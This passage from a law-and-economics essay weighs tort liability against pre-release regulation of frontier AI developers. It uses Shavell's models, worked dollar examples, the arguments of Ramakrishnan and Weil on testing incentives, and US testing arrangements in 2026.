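The government could require precautions before release instead of charging for the risk. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

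Differences in knowledge about the risk mostly favour liability over regulation, because a regulator usually knows less about a model than its developer does and may demand useless tests or miss necessary ones. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), assumes that a regulator cannot tell dangerous firms from safer ones and sets one standard for all of them. That standard is then too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the dangerous ones. But the regulator sometimes knows things that firms don't. A government might have secret intelligence about which groups are trying to make biological weapons, or might see test results from several competing developers.

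If the test is whether the developer can pay, liability suits an ordinary cyberattack by a rich company's model, and regulation suits a catastrophe. By the same test, regulation also suits small developers, and foreign developers with few assets outside their home country, if the government can make them obey.

Developers are most likely to escape suit when they publish a model's weights, because attacks that use public weights are the hardest to trace. This strengthens the case for regulation, since a rule that requires testing before publication works even if nobody can later trace the attack.

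Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts do nothing until harm occurs, while a regulator has to check firms that would never have hurt anyone. This difference matters little for the few developers at the frontier. In the $200 billion example, moving the $5 billion developer from basic to comprehensive precautions cuts the expected harm by $1.8 billion, so even a $10 million inspection would be well worthwhile. Inspecting thousands of modified models would be much harder to justify, and the government might not be able to find the people who made them.

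Shavell's model shows when it makes sense to use both liability and regulation. In a numerical example, firms could cause $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and a regulator working alone would require each to spend $86.12 on care. If every firm has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best policy combines liability with a lower standard of $70. The more dangerous firms will spend more than the standard requires because they fear being sued. If every firm has only $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing to regulation.

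The $5 billion developer's assets would cover only 2.5 percent of the cost of a $200 billion catastrophe, so its incentives from liability are far weaker than those of the poorest firms in Shavell's example. For this developer and this harm, the government would have to set the rule as if liability did not exist. For smaller attacks involving the same model, liability might still encourage the developer to do more than the rule required.

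### The harm that remains

Shavell's 1983 model covers only the precautions a firm takes. In his 2005 survey, he adds that regulation usually governs precautions but not a firm's level of activity, so a firm that obeys the rules pays nothing for the harm it still causes.

Suppose a rule requires the comprehensive regime. The $5 billion developer must then spend $200 million on safety, and the expected cost of a release to society falls from $2.01 billion to $400 million. But a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe remains, which is $200 million of expected harm. The developer's own share of that expected harm is only $5 million, so it will release the model for any gain above $205 million. The earlier release that was worth $300 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else would still go ahead.

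Adding strict liability would correct this for a developer with $200 billion, which would pay for the remaining harm itself. For the $5 billion developer, the government would have to add a charge of about $195 million to the rule, or forbid releases that do too little good. This charge would be simpler than Trout's full plan because the rule already sets the developer's level of care, so the experts would only have to estimate the danger that remains after everyone has complied.

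### Why the threat of a lawsuit may discourage testing

Rules that apply before release depend on knowing what a model can do, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason not to find out. Test records can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A developer can use the same records to show that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan thinks they will often hurt the developer more than they help.

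Suppose a model is expected to cause $1 billion of harm, and victims would win 15 percent of the time without the developer's test records and 40 percent with them. Testing then raises the developer's expected liability from $150 million to $400 million. Even if testing were free, the developer would benefit only if the results let it cut the expected harm by more than 62.5 percent.

Ramakrishnan bases the argument on legal theory and on lawsuits over toxic substances and other dangerous products, not on data from AI companies. Some developers publish results that make their models look dangerous, as Moonshot did with its hacking tests, but outsiders cannot see which tests a company decided not to run. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI because developers, unlike companies in many other industries, face no regulator that can order them to test their products.

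Switching from negligence to strict liability would not solve the problem. The developer would worry less about evidence of its carelessness and more about evidence that its model had caused the harm. Weil's punitive damages could make the problem worse. A test showing that the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe was 0.2 percent rather than 0.02 percent would raise N from $200 million to $2 billion. Weil would also hold a developer responsible for what it should have known, but a court may struggle to decide what a test nobody ran would have found.

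Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or did not hire independent investigators. He also suggests that after a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could be personally liable if their company did not use such investigators or left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. Personal liability might influence the people who decide on a release, even though their money would compensate very few victims. But all these penalties would come after the harm, and he doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to let officials or independent experts check the work before anyone gets hurt.

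This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing.

### Liability alongside rules

Weil still wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. In a 2024 exchange, he disagreed with Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil replied that regulation, like negligence law, can make companies follow established safety practices but does little to make them look for better ones. He also argued that developers who expected to be liable would adopt any obviously worthwhile precaution without a rule requiring it.

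This argument is strong for harms that a developer can pay for, but for larger harms it depends on punitive damages that courts may not allow and on smaller accidents that may not happen before a catastrophe. Weil would fill some of the gaps with mandatory insurance and government help against foreign hackers. He also thinks direct regulation of open-weight releases may be justified, because lawsuits can't address some of their effects. For example, if a published model helped Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out an unsafe model, no court would make the original publisher pay for the resulting harm.

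By late 2026 the United States had the beginnings of a system for testing models before release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice. California had also begun to require published safety plans, and New York was about to. But according to Ramakrishnan, independent testers still needed developers' permission to examine their models, so the testers had a reason not to offend the companies.

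A voluntary arrangement does little to solve the problem with testing, because a developer that fears lawsuits can test its model less thoroughly before handing it over. If the law required certain tests and gave outsiders the right to conduct them, the developer could not protect itself by staying ignorant. Liability would then give it a reason to act on the results and do more than the required tests, at least for harms it could afford to pay for.

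Congress would also have to decide whether a developer that followed the rules could still be sued. American law usually allows such suits, but courts sometimes interpret a federal safety law as replacing state liability. Weil told AXRP that any new law should include a savings clause stating that the law leaves the right to sue intact. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, are more sympathetic to protecting firms that comply. They argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes replace liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty, because the fear of a mistaken verdict can stop firms from doing useful things.

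In the $200 billion example, protection from lawsuits would save the $5 billion developer only $5 million in expected damages after it adopted the comprehensive regime. A developer with $200 billion would save $200 million, and would then release the model for any gain above $200 million instead of $400 million. Protection would therefore weaken liability most for the companies that could pay. It would be easiest to defend where a release brought large benefits to other people and the regime left very little risk.
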